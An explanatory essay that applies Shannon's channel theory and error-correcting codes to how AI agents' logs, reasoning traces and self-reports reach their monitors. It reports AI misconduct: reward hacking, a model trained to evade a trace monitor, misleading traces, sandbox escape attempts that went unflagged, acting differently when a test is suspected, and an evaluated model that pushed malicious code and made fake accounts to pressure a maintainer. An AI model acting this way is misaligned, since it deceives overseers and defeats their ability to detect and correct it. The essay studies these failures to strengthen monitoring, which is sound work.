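# Error-Correcting Codes and the Integrity of Reports from AI Systems to Their Monitors

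## A reporting path described as a communication channel

An error-correcting code is an agreed rule for adding redundancy to a message so that the receiver can detect or correct errors in transmission. Disks, phone networks and most other digital equipment depend on such codes. Their theory goes back to two papers in the journal of the American telephone company Bell. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, worked out how much information a noisy link can carry. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, started from a problem with large computing machines, which had to perform long runs of operations without a single error in the end result.

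People who oversee AI systems also rely on messages that may arrive wrong. An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, produces text, records and answers to questions, which someone must use to judge whether it did anything that needs attention. Can redundancy protect these signals as it protects data? *Information Theory and Cryptography*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, calls for related research into provable limits on what AI systems can hide or reveal about their behaviour, using tools such as entropy and channel capacity.

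### Shannon's picture and its counterpart in oversight

Shannon divided a communication system into five parts. An information source produces a message. A transmitter, or encoder, turns the message into a signal, and a channel carries the signal and may disturb it. A receiver, or decoder, reconstructs the message from what arrives and passes it to its destination. Shannon left out meaning, writing that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The problem was to reproduce at one point a message selected at another, so a false message that arrives intact counts as a success.

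In oversight, the source is the agent's conduct. The encoder is the *reporter*, the AI system (or part of one) whose output should tell others what it did. The decoder is the *monitor*, the person, program or model that receives reports and decides whether something needs attention. A *channel* is any link whose output may differ from its input, and the probability of each output given each input fully describes the channel. The *reporting path* is the series of links from the conduct, through the record of it, to the monitor's decision.

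UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes four things a monitor can examine: the model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its external actions and its messages to other agents. The chain of thought, or *reasoning trace*, is the text that a language model writes step by step before it gives its final answer or acts. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) rate it the most informative monitoring signal currently available and note that AI systems are increasingly the ones reading it. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), the logs, traces and activations that AI systems generate make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work.

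| Signal | Encoder | Channel | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model, as it writes | Storage and any shortening of the text | A person or second model that reads it |
| Log | Software that records the agent's actions | Collection and retention of the records | An alert rule or an investigator |
| Self-report | The model, when asked to account for its work | The report's route to the operator | The operator, or a program that sorts the answers |
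| Verdict of a model judge | The agent whose transcript the judge reads | The judge: transcript in, verdict out | The operator who acts on the verdict |

The table lists a model judge, which is a language model that grades or flags another model's work, as both a decoder and a channel. Both descriptions are valid: an auditor can treat the judge as a channel to measure how often its verdicts are wrong, or as a decoder to examine how it reaches them and improve it.

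### The running example

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agent jobs a day, and on average 10 of them contain a reportable incident. Each job produces a one-bit report, 1 for an incident and 0 for none. The monitor misreads each report with probability 1%, whether it is a 1 or a 0, and independently of the others.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone observes it. For a quantity X with outcomes of probability p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

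H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits.

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A yes-or-no report on whether a job had an incident, when the chance is one in a thousand, has only 0.0114 bits, because the answer is nearly always "no". The day's 10,000 reports together carry about 114 bits.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits of uncertainty about one quantity that learning another removes, on average:

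I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here X is what the reporter sent, Y is what the monitor read, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, which Shannon called the equivocation. In his example, a link with the same 1% error rate carries 1,000 random binary digits a second. It conveys 919 bits of information a second, which is less than the 990 digits that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which ten are wrong.

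*Capacity* is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce, C = max I(X;Y). If a channel flips each bit with probability 1%, its capacity is 1 − H(0.01) = 0.919 bits per use, where H(0.01) is the entropy of an event with a 1% chance. At ten thousand uses a day, the channel could therefore carry about 9,190 bits daily, about eighty times the information in the reports.

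Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem gives capacity its practical meaning. Let a source produce H bits in a given period and let the channel have capacity C over the same period. If H ≤ C, some code delivers the source's output with an error rate as low as desired. If H > C, no code can bring the equivocation below H − C. At any fixed rate below capacity, the sender can make errors as rare as desired by encoding long enough blocks together. Before Shannon, it was natural to expect that ever greater reliability would need ever more redundancy, pushing the rate toward zero. Shannon proved the theorem by averaging over all the ways of assigning messages to signals at random. The average error is small, so at least one assignment must be good, but the proof does not identify which.

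With 114 bits to send and room for 9,190, the operator seems to have nothing to worry about. But look at what happens if the monitor simply reads the reports as they come. The share of jobs flagged follows from a formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026):

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

where θ is the true share of incidents, q₁ (the sensitivity) is the probability of a flag given an incident, and q₀ (the specificity) is the probability of no flag given a clean job. With θ = 0.001 and both rates at 0.99, p is about 0.011. That makes roughly 110 flags a day, about 10 of them real and 100 of them false alarms. A monitor that ignored every flag would make fewer mistakes, 10 a day instead of 100, though they would be the 10 that matter. In bits, unprotected reading delivers about 64 of the day's 114.

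The remedy is to use the spare capacity. Instead of one bit per job, the reporter could send the numbers of the jobs that contained incidents. A job number below 10,000 fits in 14 bits, so a typical day's list takes 140 bits. With 10,000 uses of the channel, about 71 are available for each bit, which leaves ample room for redundancy. But good codes work on long blocks, which adds a delay that the capacity figures do not show. An operator who pools a day's reports learns about a morning deletion at the end of the day.

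An error rate of 1% in both directions is optimistic. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that errs on 30% of one class of answers and 10% of the other. A monitor that flagged 30% of clean jobs and missed 10% of incidents would raise about 3,000 false alarms a day. The channel's capacity would still be about 0.3 bits per use, or nearly 3,000 bits a day, which is far more than the 114 bits needed. When the noise is random, capacity therefore rarely limits an operator with few incidents and many reports.

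Real error rates take some care to obtain. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to produce a separate self-report on whether it had followed its instructions. The four outcomes (complied or not, confessed or not) are those of a channel with one bit in and one bit out. OpenAI puts false negatives at 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to induce misbehaviour. As worded, this is the probability that the model both breaks its instructions and fails to confess. The channel description requires the probability that the model fails to confess *given* that it broke its instructions, which is higher. If the model had broken its instructions in half the cases, that probability would be 8.8%.

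Incidents that nobody noticed are also missing from any sample used to measure the miss rate. UK AISI tested a cheating monitor on examples staff had identified by hand, and treated the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved, and found that a new monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only low-severity actions. Both tests measure misses on the kinds of incident people already know how to find.

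### Why the redundancy has to come before the noise

A natural response to 100 false alarms is to hire a better reader. The *data-processing inequality* sets a limit on this. Let W be the conduct, X the report as sent and Y the report as received, and suppose that Y depends on W only through X. Then

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

Processing a report cannot add information about the conduct. The information that X and Y jointly give about W equals both I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) and I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y). The term I(W;Y|X) is zero because Y adds no information about W once X is known, and I(W;X|Y) cannot be negative, so I(W;Y) cannot exceed I(W;X).

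The same holds for every later link. In the running example, the received reports hold 64 bits about the day's incidents, so no judge working from those reports alone can recover more than 64 bits. More information has to come from redundancy that the reporter adds before the misreading occurs, from another reading of the original reports, or from *independent evidence*, which is information about the same conduct that reaches the monitor through a link the reporter cannot influence.

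Anwar, Bakker and colleagues apply a case of this inequality to reasoning traces in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). Given the prompt, a trace cannot carry more information about an attribute of the model's output, such as whether code passes its tests by cheating, than it carries about the output itself. If the trace carries no information about the output, a monitor that reads it can do no better than one that sees only the prompt. But a trace can also carry a lot of information about the output and none about the cheating.

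### How distance between codewords corrects errors

*Algebra in Algorithmic Coding Theory* (Sudan, 2025) gives an example of what a code must prevent. The sender transmits "WE ARE NOT READY", one letter is corrupted, and the receiver reads "WE ARE NOW READY". Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about half redundant, which is why readers can restore many garbled letters from context. A reasoning trace in English has this protection without an added code. But the redundancy is not placed where it is needed, so two valid sentences with opposite meanings can still differ by one letter.

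A code fixes this by restricting the sender to a chosen set of words, the codewords. The *Hamming distance* between two words of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ, and the *minimum distance* d of a code is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. The *rate* is the number of message bits per transmitted bit. Take a reporter that needs to send one of four reports and has five bits for it:

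| Report | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Nothing to report | 00000 |
| Unauthorised data access | 01011 |
| Destructive change | 10101 |
| Tampering with tests | 11110 |

Every pair differs in at least three positions, so d = 3. Two message bits travel in five, so the rate is 2/5.

Suppose the reporter sends 10101 and the third bit flips. The monitor receives 10001 and picks the nearest codeword, which is 10101. If the first bit flips as well, the monitor receives 00001. The nearest codeword is now 00000, so the monitor reads a report of a destructive change as "nothing to report". It could have noticed the error if it had used the code only to detect errors and not to correct them, because 00001 is not a codeword.

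Any code with minimum distance d corrects up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ errors, where the brackets mean rounding down. If a received word were within that many steps of two different codewords, those codewords would be at most d − 1 steps apart, which is impossible because the minimum distance is d.

An *erasure* is a symbol that the receiver knows to be missing, whereas an error is a wrong symbol that looks valid. The same code corrects d − 1 erasures, here two. If 10101 arrives as 1??01, only one codeword fits the remaining bits. If two codewords fit, they would differ only in the erased positions, but any two codewords differ in at least d positions. The code cannot always correct three erasures. For example, ?0?0? fits both 10101 and 00000.

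At the running example's 1% error rate, two unprotected bits arrive with at least one error about 2% of the time, while the five-bit codeword has two or more errors about 0.1% of the time. The code's guarantee against a single error holds even if an opponent chooses which bit to flip. Sudan traces this worst-case view to Hamming, whereas Shannon treated errors as random.

The distinction between errors and erasures is useful in designing a reporting path. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documents a service that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and sends alerts to the customers who run them. If an alert arrives with its reason field empty, that is an erasure, and the customer knows to look further. But the service does not monitor requests made through one of the company's older interfaces. A customer who forgets this will read the absence of alerts as "nothing to report", which is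 an error. Sending an explicit all-clear for every job checked turns such errors into erasures, because the customer can see when an all-clear is missing. A code of a given distance can correct about twice as many erasures as errors.

### What the theorem assumes about sender, receiver and noise

Shannon's theorem makes three assumptions that a telephone engineer could take for granted. The following sections drop them one at a time.

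The channel model assumes that the sender follows the code, as a transmitter is built to do. Nobody has built a language model to encode its conduct in its reasoning trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace as a representation that training shapes to help produce a high-reward answer, and which a monitor then reuses for a different purpose. A distinction that matters only to the monitor may therefore never enter the text, even when the model has no reason to hide it.

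*The receiver knows the code.* This assumption may fail even when a trace is in plain English, because a model could come to use ordinary words in a private sense. To guard against this when training a model to make its traces more informative, Anwar and colleagues penalise changes in which outputs follow from a given trace, which discourages the model from inventing new meanings.

Shannon treated noise as a matter of chance, independent of what the sender wants. A monitor's errors may not be random, because a strategic reporter, which sends whatever leads the monitor to the conclusion it prefers, will favour reports that the monitor misreads. Anwar and colleagues produced a small example by training a 7-billion-parameter model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning trace. After training, the monitor flagged 1.4% of the solutions that cheated and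 2.9% of those that did not. A channel with those flag rates has a capacity of about 0.002 bits per use, so ten thousand verdicts could carry at most about 20 bits, too few for the 114 bits in the operator's daily reports.

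## Finding where information is lost between conduct and report

To audit a reporting path, the auditor first chooses one kind of incident, such as an agent deleting a customer's backups, and draws every link between the deletion and the person who could respond: the log entry, the reasoning trace, storage, any summary, the monitor's verdict and the inbox that receives it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template. The task layer contains the AI system, its users and the organisation around them, and the oversight layer contains the overseers with their tools and rules. Information flows from the task layer to the oversight layer, and interventions flow back. The drawing should include the path for interventions, because a report achieves nothing if it reaches someone who cannot stop the job.

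The drawing should also show links that bypass the reporter. UK AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity evaluation so that it had no solution. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation's infrastructure, which set off a security alert in AISI's systems. A diagram of only the model's transcript would have left out the alert, which was the link that worked.

### Six kinds of fault

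With the path drawn, the auditor can sort each known or suspected failure into one of six classes.

| Fault | What the auditor finds | Where to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| No record made | Nothing about the incident exists apart from its effects | Logging |
| Record uninformative | A record exists, but it would look the same without the incident | What the reporter writes |
| Record misread | The record shows the incident and the monitor's verdict is wrong | The monitor |
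| Record late | The verdict is right but comes after the last moment to act | Timing of collection and review |
| Record altered | The text that arrives differs from the text as written | Storage and transport |
| Record false | The record arrived intact and misdescribes the conduct | Independent evidence, or the reporter's incentives |

An error-correcting code can repair misreading and alteration, because both happen after the reporter has written the record. It cannot help if nobody made a record, or if the record was false from the start or never distinguished the incident from normal work. Long blocks add delay, so they can make late reports even later. An operator who adds redundancy before identifying the types of fault may therefore spend money on the wrong stage of reporting.

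Several monitoring failures of 2026 fit these classes. On 2 December, UK AISI published results from its pre-deployment tests, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. One result concerns work that leaves *no record*. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems of about 6 minutes. This result measures ability and is not an incident, but it shows how much thinking a model can now do that a reader of its trace would never see. In the same tests, recent models were better at leaving specified content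 out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

AISI's own incident of July 2026 looks like a *late* record. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists three changes the institute made before resuming its riskiest tests, including real-time monitoring of evaluations. This suggests that records of the conduct existed but nobody read them in time to intervene. Whether a record is late depends on the kind of oversight it is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight,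 which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for trends over days or weeks. A transcript that someone reads a week later is useless for real-time oversight but still good for systemic oversight.

The same incident also produced a false, or at least misleading, record. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the written reasoning would have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake about where it was. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and advise evaluators to count such conduct as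 evidence of an alignment failure even when the trace mentions a simulation.

In another result from the December tests, it is harder to tell where information was lost. Models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alert, against less than 15% for earlier models. (The model refused in 64% of all trials, so the successes amount to about 16% of trials. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.) In those successes, the monitor received the record of actions but did not flag it. Either the record was uninformative or the monitor misread it, and it takes a measurement to tell which. If the record was uninformative, a better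 monitor would not help, and the operator should add another signal, such as the reasoning trace. If the monitor misread it, the record already contains the information the operator needs.

### How much a record carries

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well others can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Anwar and colleagues give auditors a way to calculate this, at least for reasoning traces. In their setup, X is the prompt, Z is the trace, O is the output, and Y is the attribute the monitor is checking for, such as whether a program passes its tests by cheating. The model writes Z after reading X, and O after reading X and Z. Y depends only on X and O.

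Now compare two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that sees the prompt and the trace. Each names the most probable value of Y. The difference in their accuracy is the uplift δ from reading the trace, and

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)),

where I(Y;Z|X) is the information the trace gives about the attribute once the prompt is known, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The proof first fixes a prompt and a trace. The trace can raise the probability of the best guess by at most the total difference between the distributions over Y with and without it. Pinsker's inequality bounds this difference by √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The proof then averages this bound over prompts and traces. Moving the average inside the square root can only increase the bound, and the average of D is I(Y;Z|X) by definition.

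Suppose an auditor assembles a sample in which half the jobs contain an incident and the prompts give no hint which. The prompt-only monitor is right 50% of the time. For a trace reader to be right 90% of the time, the gain δ must be 0.4, so the traces must carry at least 0.4²/2 = 0.08 nats each, or about 0.12 bits. *Fano's inequality*, which relates error rates to remaining uncertainty, gives a tighter minimum. A monitor that errs 10% of the time on an even yes-or-no question has at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so the trace must supply at least the other 0.53 bits. The square-root bound is most useful for showing that a trace with almost no information cannot help any monitor much.

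The bound is close to useless on live traffic. In the running example, a monitor that labels every job clean is right 99.9% of the time, so no trace can improve its accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. For a trace that reveals every incident, the bound is √(2 × 0.0079), or 12.6 percentage points, which is correct but too loose to help the operator. Accuracy is the wrong measure when incidents are rare, so an auditor should use a balanced sample or report misses and false alarms separately.

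### Why an informative trace can still be useless

That a trace can tell much about the output and nothing about Y follows from an identity that Anwar and colleagues derive from the chain rule for mutual information:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

The left side is all the information the trace contains about the output. On the right, the first term is the information about the attribute, and the second is the rest. The second term can equal the whole left side. For example, suppose an agent moves a database by one of four equally likely methods and, independently, deletes the old backup half the time. If its trace records the method but never mentions the backup, the trace contains 2 bits about the output and zero bits about the deletion.

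Anwar and colleagues accept only half of a common argument for reading traces, which is that if a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the reasoning must contain what the monitor needs. They agree that a model that needs the trace to do the task will write one that is informative about the output, which is necessary for monitoring. But the informative part may be about the method and not the backup.

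Under the same assumptions, Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so the output always carries at least as much information about Y as the trace does. An ideal monitor would read the program and ignore the reasoning. Yet OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Both can be true because mutual information doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. A program may contain proof of cheating that would take hours to find, while the trace may contain the plan in a single sentence. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They are also unsure whether their set-up covers attributes that are not properties of the output, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested.

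### Separating a poor record from a poor reader

To study real monitors, Anwar and colleagues treat the monitor's work as two steps. The monitor first forms an expectation q(O|X,Z) of what the model will output, given its trace. It then judges that output with a rule v(Y|X,O), which may differ from the true rule g. The accuracy it loses compared with an ideal trace reader is at most √(2ε), and ε is no larger than the sum of two terms:

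- the *information gap*, the average divergence between the model's true output probabilities, given prompt and trace, and the monitor's q
- the *elicitation error*, the average divergence between the true rule g and the monitor's rule v.

Two simple tests can help distinguish a monitor's elicitation error from its information gap. In the first, the monitor sees the output itself and judges whether it is an incident. Mistakes here are elicitation errors. In the second, the monitor sees only the trace and predicts what the model will output. Mistakes here suggest an information gap. If the monitor passes both tests but still misses incidents in ordinary use, the trace is probably the cause.

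The two problems also need different repairs. An operator can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples from the model it watches. Using a copy of that model as the monitor removes the gap entirely, though the copy may also share the original's mistakes. Reducing elicitation error takes a more capable monitor, more computing time per verdict, or better instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models, and they cite cases in which misleading rationalisations in a trace distracted the monitor. Because the limit on lost accuracy depends on a square root, partial repairs bring modest gains. If the information gap is 0.005 nats and the elicitation error is 0.015, the loss in accuracy is at most 20 percentage points, and removing the information gap lowers that maximum only to about 17.

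To estimate how much information a trace carries about the output, the researchers let the model answer each prompt 16 times. For each answer, they take the probability that the model gives it after its own trace and divide by the average probability that the model gives the same answer after each of the 16 traces. The estimate is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio. If an answer has probability 0.5 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other fifteen, the average is 0.125 and the ratio is 4, so the estimate is 2 bits. The estimate cannot exceed 4 bits, because the answer's own trace is one of the 16 in the average. It also understates the true value. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which a developer has but an outside customer usually does not.

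*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes another metric and three families of evaluation: intervention, process and outcome-property. The attribute Y is a property of the output, so it belongs in the outcome-property family.

### What training does to the information in a trace

Anwar and colleagues tested their account using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. They built three tasks, each with a loophole in the reward.

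In MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the model sees two tests and is rewarded for passing them, while a third, hidden test checks whether the program works in general. BigMath contains hard mathematics questions, and its checker accepts any negative number as well as the right answer. The instructions to the model hinted that negative answers would be rewarded. In the Lean4 task, the model translates a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It is rewarded if the result compiles, so an empty statement that compiles earns the same reward as a faithful one. The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and another copy of Qwen2.5 monitored them by reading the prompt and the trace.

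The researchers compared several rewards. One was based on task performance alone. Another added a bonus when the monitor detected no cheating, which puts pressure on the model to appear honest. A third added a further bonus for the estimated mutual information between the trace and the output. This last bonus doesn't require labels that identify which answers cheat.

| Task | Reward | Monitor correct | Answers that cheat | Genuine successes |
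|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task only | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| MBPP | Task and monitor's approval | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| MBPP | Task, approval and information | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| BigMath | Task only | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| BigMath | Task and monitor's approval | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| BigMath | Task, approval and information | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Lean4 | Task only | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Lean4 | Task and monitor's approval | 1% | 98% | 1% |
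| Lean4 | Task, approval and information | 51% | 26% | 23% |

The task-only rows for BigMath and Lean4 are the most important for an operator. These models were not rewarded for fooling a monitor, but they still learned to write traces that read like honest work, with correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that used the loophole. The monitor's accuracy and the estimated information between trace and output both fell sharply during training. A developer can therefore lose the signal without ever training against its monitor. The result also held for Gemma, a model from another family. When Gemma was trained on the Lean4 task for the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell from 73% to 17%.

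The monitor's 92% accuracy on MBPP under the task reward does not make MBPP an exception, because 96% of the answers cheated and a monitor that flagged every answer would have done better. The same caution applies to the successes. On BigMath with the information bonus, a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored 99%, against the real monitor's 94%. On Lean4 it would have scored 74% against 51%, and since only 26% of answers cheated, the real monitor must have wrongly flagged at least 23% of all answers. These accuracy figures do not establish that the traces became useful to this monitor. The fall in cheating is much better evidence that the bonus helped. However, the models had lower rates of genuine success with the bonus than when the researchers rewarded genuine success directly, which produced rates of 78% on MBPP, 24% on BigMath and 34% on Lean4.

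The weaker Lean4 result illustrates how information between trace and output can be necessary for monitoring without being sufficient. The bonus raised the estimated information to about three times its level under the genuine reward, yet the monitor was right less often (51% against 79%). Part of the increase came from copying. The complete final answer appeared word for word in 53% of the traces, which never happened under the genuine reward. The researchers interpret these copies as drafts, since the model sometimes revised them before answering. When they removed all copied passages, the monitor's accuracy hardly changed, going from 51.2% to 51.6%.

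To test whether a model that understood the bonus could exploit it, the researchers trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions under three sets of instructions. The first was standard, the second told the model that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and the third described the estimator and ways to game it. The share of traces that stated the answer at least twice was 4% under the first set, 55% under the second and 26% under the third. The estimate rose from 0.051 under the first to 0.064 under the second and 0.058 under the third. Under all three, a model judge found explicit attempts at gaming in about 1% of cases or fewer. Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models could game the bonus but mostly do not, and that repeating an answer adds little to it because the estimate compares each trace with fifteen others. That seems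 fair for the reward, but an auditor should not rely on the estimate alone, because it rose by a quarter when the model was told what the evaluator rewards.

A deeper weakness is that the estimate depends on what the *model* can infer from its own trace, so a trace in a private code would score well. The researchers saw signs of this when they rewarded a small model for correctly solving simple equations that the monitor expected it to get wrong. In one of five runs with the information bonus, the trace became unreadable to the monitor while the estimate reached its highest value in the experiment. The model also stopped solving the equations, so it gained nothing from the change. The researchers suggest computing the estimate with the monitor's probabilities instead, which would give no credit for anything the monitor cannot decode.

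### Relays and summaries

Few monitors read original records. An agent's steps go to a model that summarises them, the summaries go to a model that ranks them, and a person sees the top of the list. Each relay is another channel. A code on a later link can deliver a summary without errors, but by the data-processing inequality it cannot restore what the summary left out.

Losses compound when a report passes through several relays. In the running example, a day's reports carry 114 bits about 10 incidents. If each relay omits one incident in five at random and invents none, 8 incidents and 87 bits remain after one relay, 6.4 incidents and 68 bits after two, and 5.1 incidents and 53 bits after three. Each relay preserves 80% of the incidents it receives, but the person at the end learns of only about half. Real omissions are also unlikely to be random. A summariser keeps what looks important,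 and an incident that looked routine to the agent may look routine to the summariser too.

Information can be lost as early as the model's final answer, because the answer condenses the work that led to it. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own reasoning. When automated graders marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, the pseudonymous researcher peralice at first thought the graders were wrong, because the model's descriptions of the solutions sounded honest (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). On a closer look, the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, which changed what the solution did, and only someone with the code could have noticed.

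Safeguards against loss have to be in place before a report is relayed. The reporter can write incidents into a separate field that every summariser must copy unchanged. Each summary can list the jobs it covers, which turns an unnoticed omission into an erasure, a loss whose position is known. The operator can keep the originals and check a random sample against the summaries. To measure the loss, an auditor can put 50 known incidents into the original records and count how many the summary mentions. If it mentions 40, the estimated survival rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%.

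### The last link is a person

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the same reasoning to people who give feedback to AI systems. In Cao's model, what a person wants (U) first becomes a judgment in the person's head (H) and then a visible signal (Y), such as a rating. Given the context S, the information that gets through cannot exceed the smaller of two capacities:

I(U;Y|S) ≤ min(C_cog, C_art).

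C_cog limits how much of what matters enters a person's judgment, and C_art limits how much of that judgment the person can express. Cao thinks C_cog is usually the bottleneck.

Fano's inequality then sets a floor on error. Take M equally likely situations, each calling for a different response, and let a wrong response cost 1 and a right one 0. With the capacity C in bits, the average cost is at least

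1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

The same bound applies to a reviewer at the end of a reporting path. Suppose there are 16 possible responses to an incident, but the review form offers only "approve" and "reject". The form passes on one bit, so the system responds wrongly at least 1 − 2/4 = 50% of the time. The true error rate is higher, because with two possible signals the system can choose correctly in at most 2 of the 16 situations. A form that lets the reviewer pass on 4 bits removes this limit, provided the reviewer has worked out which response is right.

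Cao stresses that more labels alone cannot get below the floor. In the model, each decision rests on one piece of feedback, and feedback on other cases adds no information about the case being decided. But a second reviewer of the same case does add information, provided the two reviewers do not make the same mistakes. The formula's accuracy also depends on the value of C, which an operator would have to measure for its own reviewers and forms.

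A reviewer's time is also limited. In the running example, the monitor raises about 110 flags a day, of which 10 are real. A reviewer who has time for only 30, and takes them in no particular order, will see fewer than 3 of the real incidents on average. Richer logs would make this worse by giving the reviewer more to read. Ranking the flags or reducing false alarms would help.

### Calibration with known cases

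The standard way to measure what a radio channel does to a signal is to send *pilot symbols*, whose values the receiver already knows, among the data. The receiver compares the symbols that arrive with the ones it expected and corrects the surrounding data accordingly. An operator can test a reporting path in a similar way, by planting known incidents at the start and counting how many lead to the right decision at the end. If an incident disappears, the operator can use the intermediate records to find where it was lost.

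To be 95% confident that a path misses fewer than 1% of incidents, the auditor needs about 300 planted cases with no misses, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. Planting ten a day takes a month and doubles the number of incidents in the running example. Somebody must keep a list of the planted cases, and reviewers spend time on the flags they raise.

The choice of cases matters at least as much as their number. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production. They kept the tasks and the setting fixed and changed only how they generated the examples of harmful behaviour. The measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.0%. For the operator with 10 incidents a day, the monitor would miss about 18 incidents a year at the lowest rate and 840 at the highest. Griffin and colleagues add that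 artificial cases can contain visible signs that they are artificial, which affect the monitor's verdict. They consider it an open problem to argue convincingly that a set of such cases represents real use.

Pilot symbols work because they cross the same channel as the data at nearly the same moment, and the channel affects both in the same way. A language model, however, might handle test cases differently from ordinary work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes a test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which the model considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

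Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports its safety tests, tries to measure whether the model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, beyond just considering it. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal state reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's treatment of the situation as a test connects to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour, which readers need to correct the card's other results. This is a good objection, because an engineer who knows that 43% of pilot symbols went through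 a different channel still needs to know how different that channel was.

peralice made a small attempt at measuring the effect. The test was a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment belongs to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the same ratio held for the running example, an operator who had estimated 10 incidents a day from tests that the model recognised would really have about 49.

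Recognition can also distort the estimated miss rate, because a model that suspects a test may report its conduct more fully. Let m be the share of planted incidents that the path catches and r the share in which the model recognised the test. Write a for the catch rate in recognised cases and b for the rate in the others. Then m = ra + (1 − r)b, and since a cannot exceed 1,

b ≥ (m − r)/(1 − r).

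Suppose the path catches 99% of planted incidents. If r is 43%, the catch rate in unrecognised cases is at least 98%, so the calibration still roughly holds. If r is 96%, the guaranteed rate drops to 75%, and the operator might be missing 2.5 incidents a day instead of one every ten days. If the path had caught only 95% of the planted cases, an r of 96% would leave no guarantee. These are worst cases, and the two values of r come from other kinds of tests, so they only illustrate the size of the problem. Planting more cases would narrow the uncertainty about m but would not reduce the gap between m and b.

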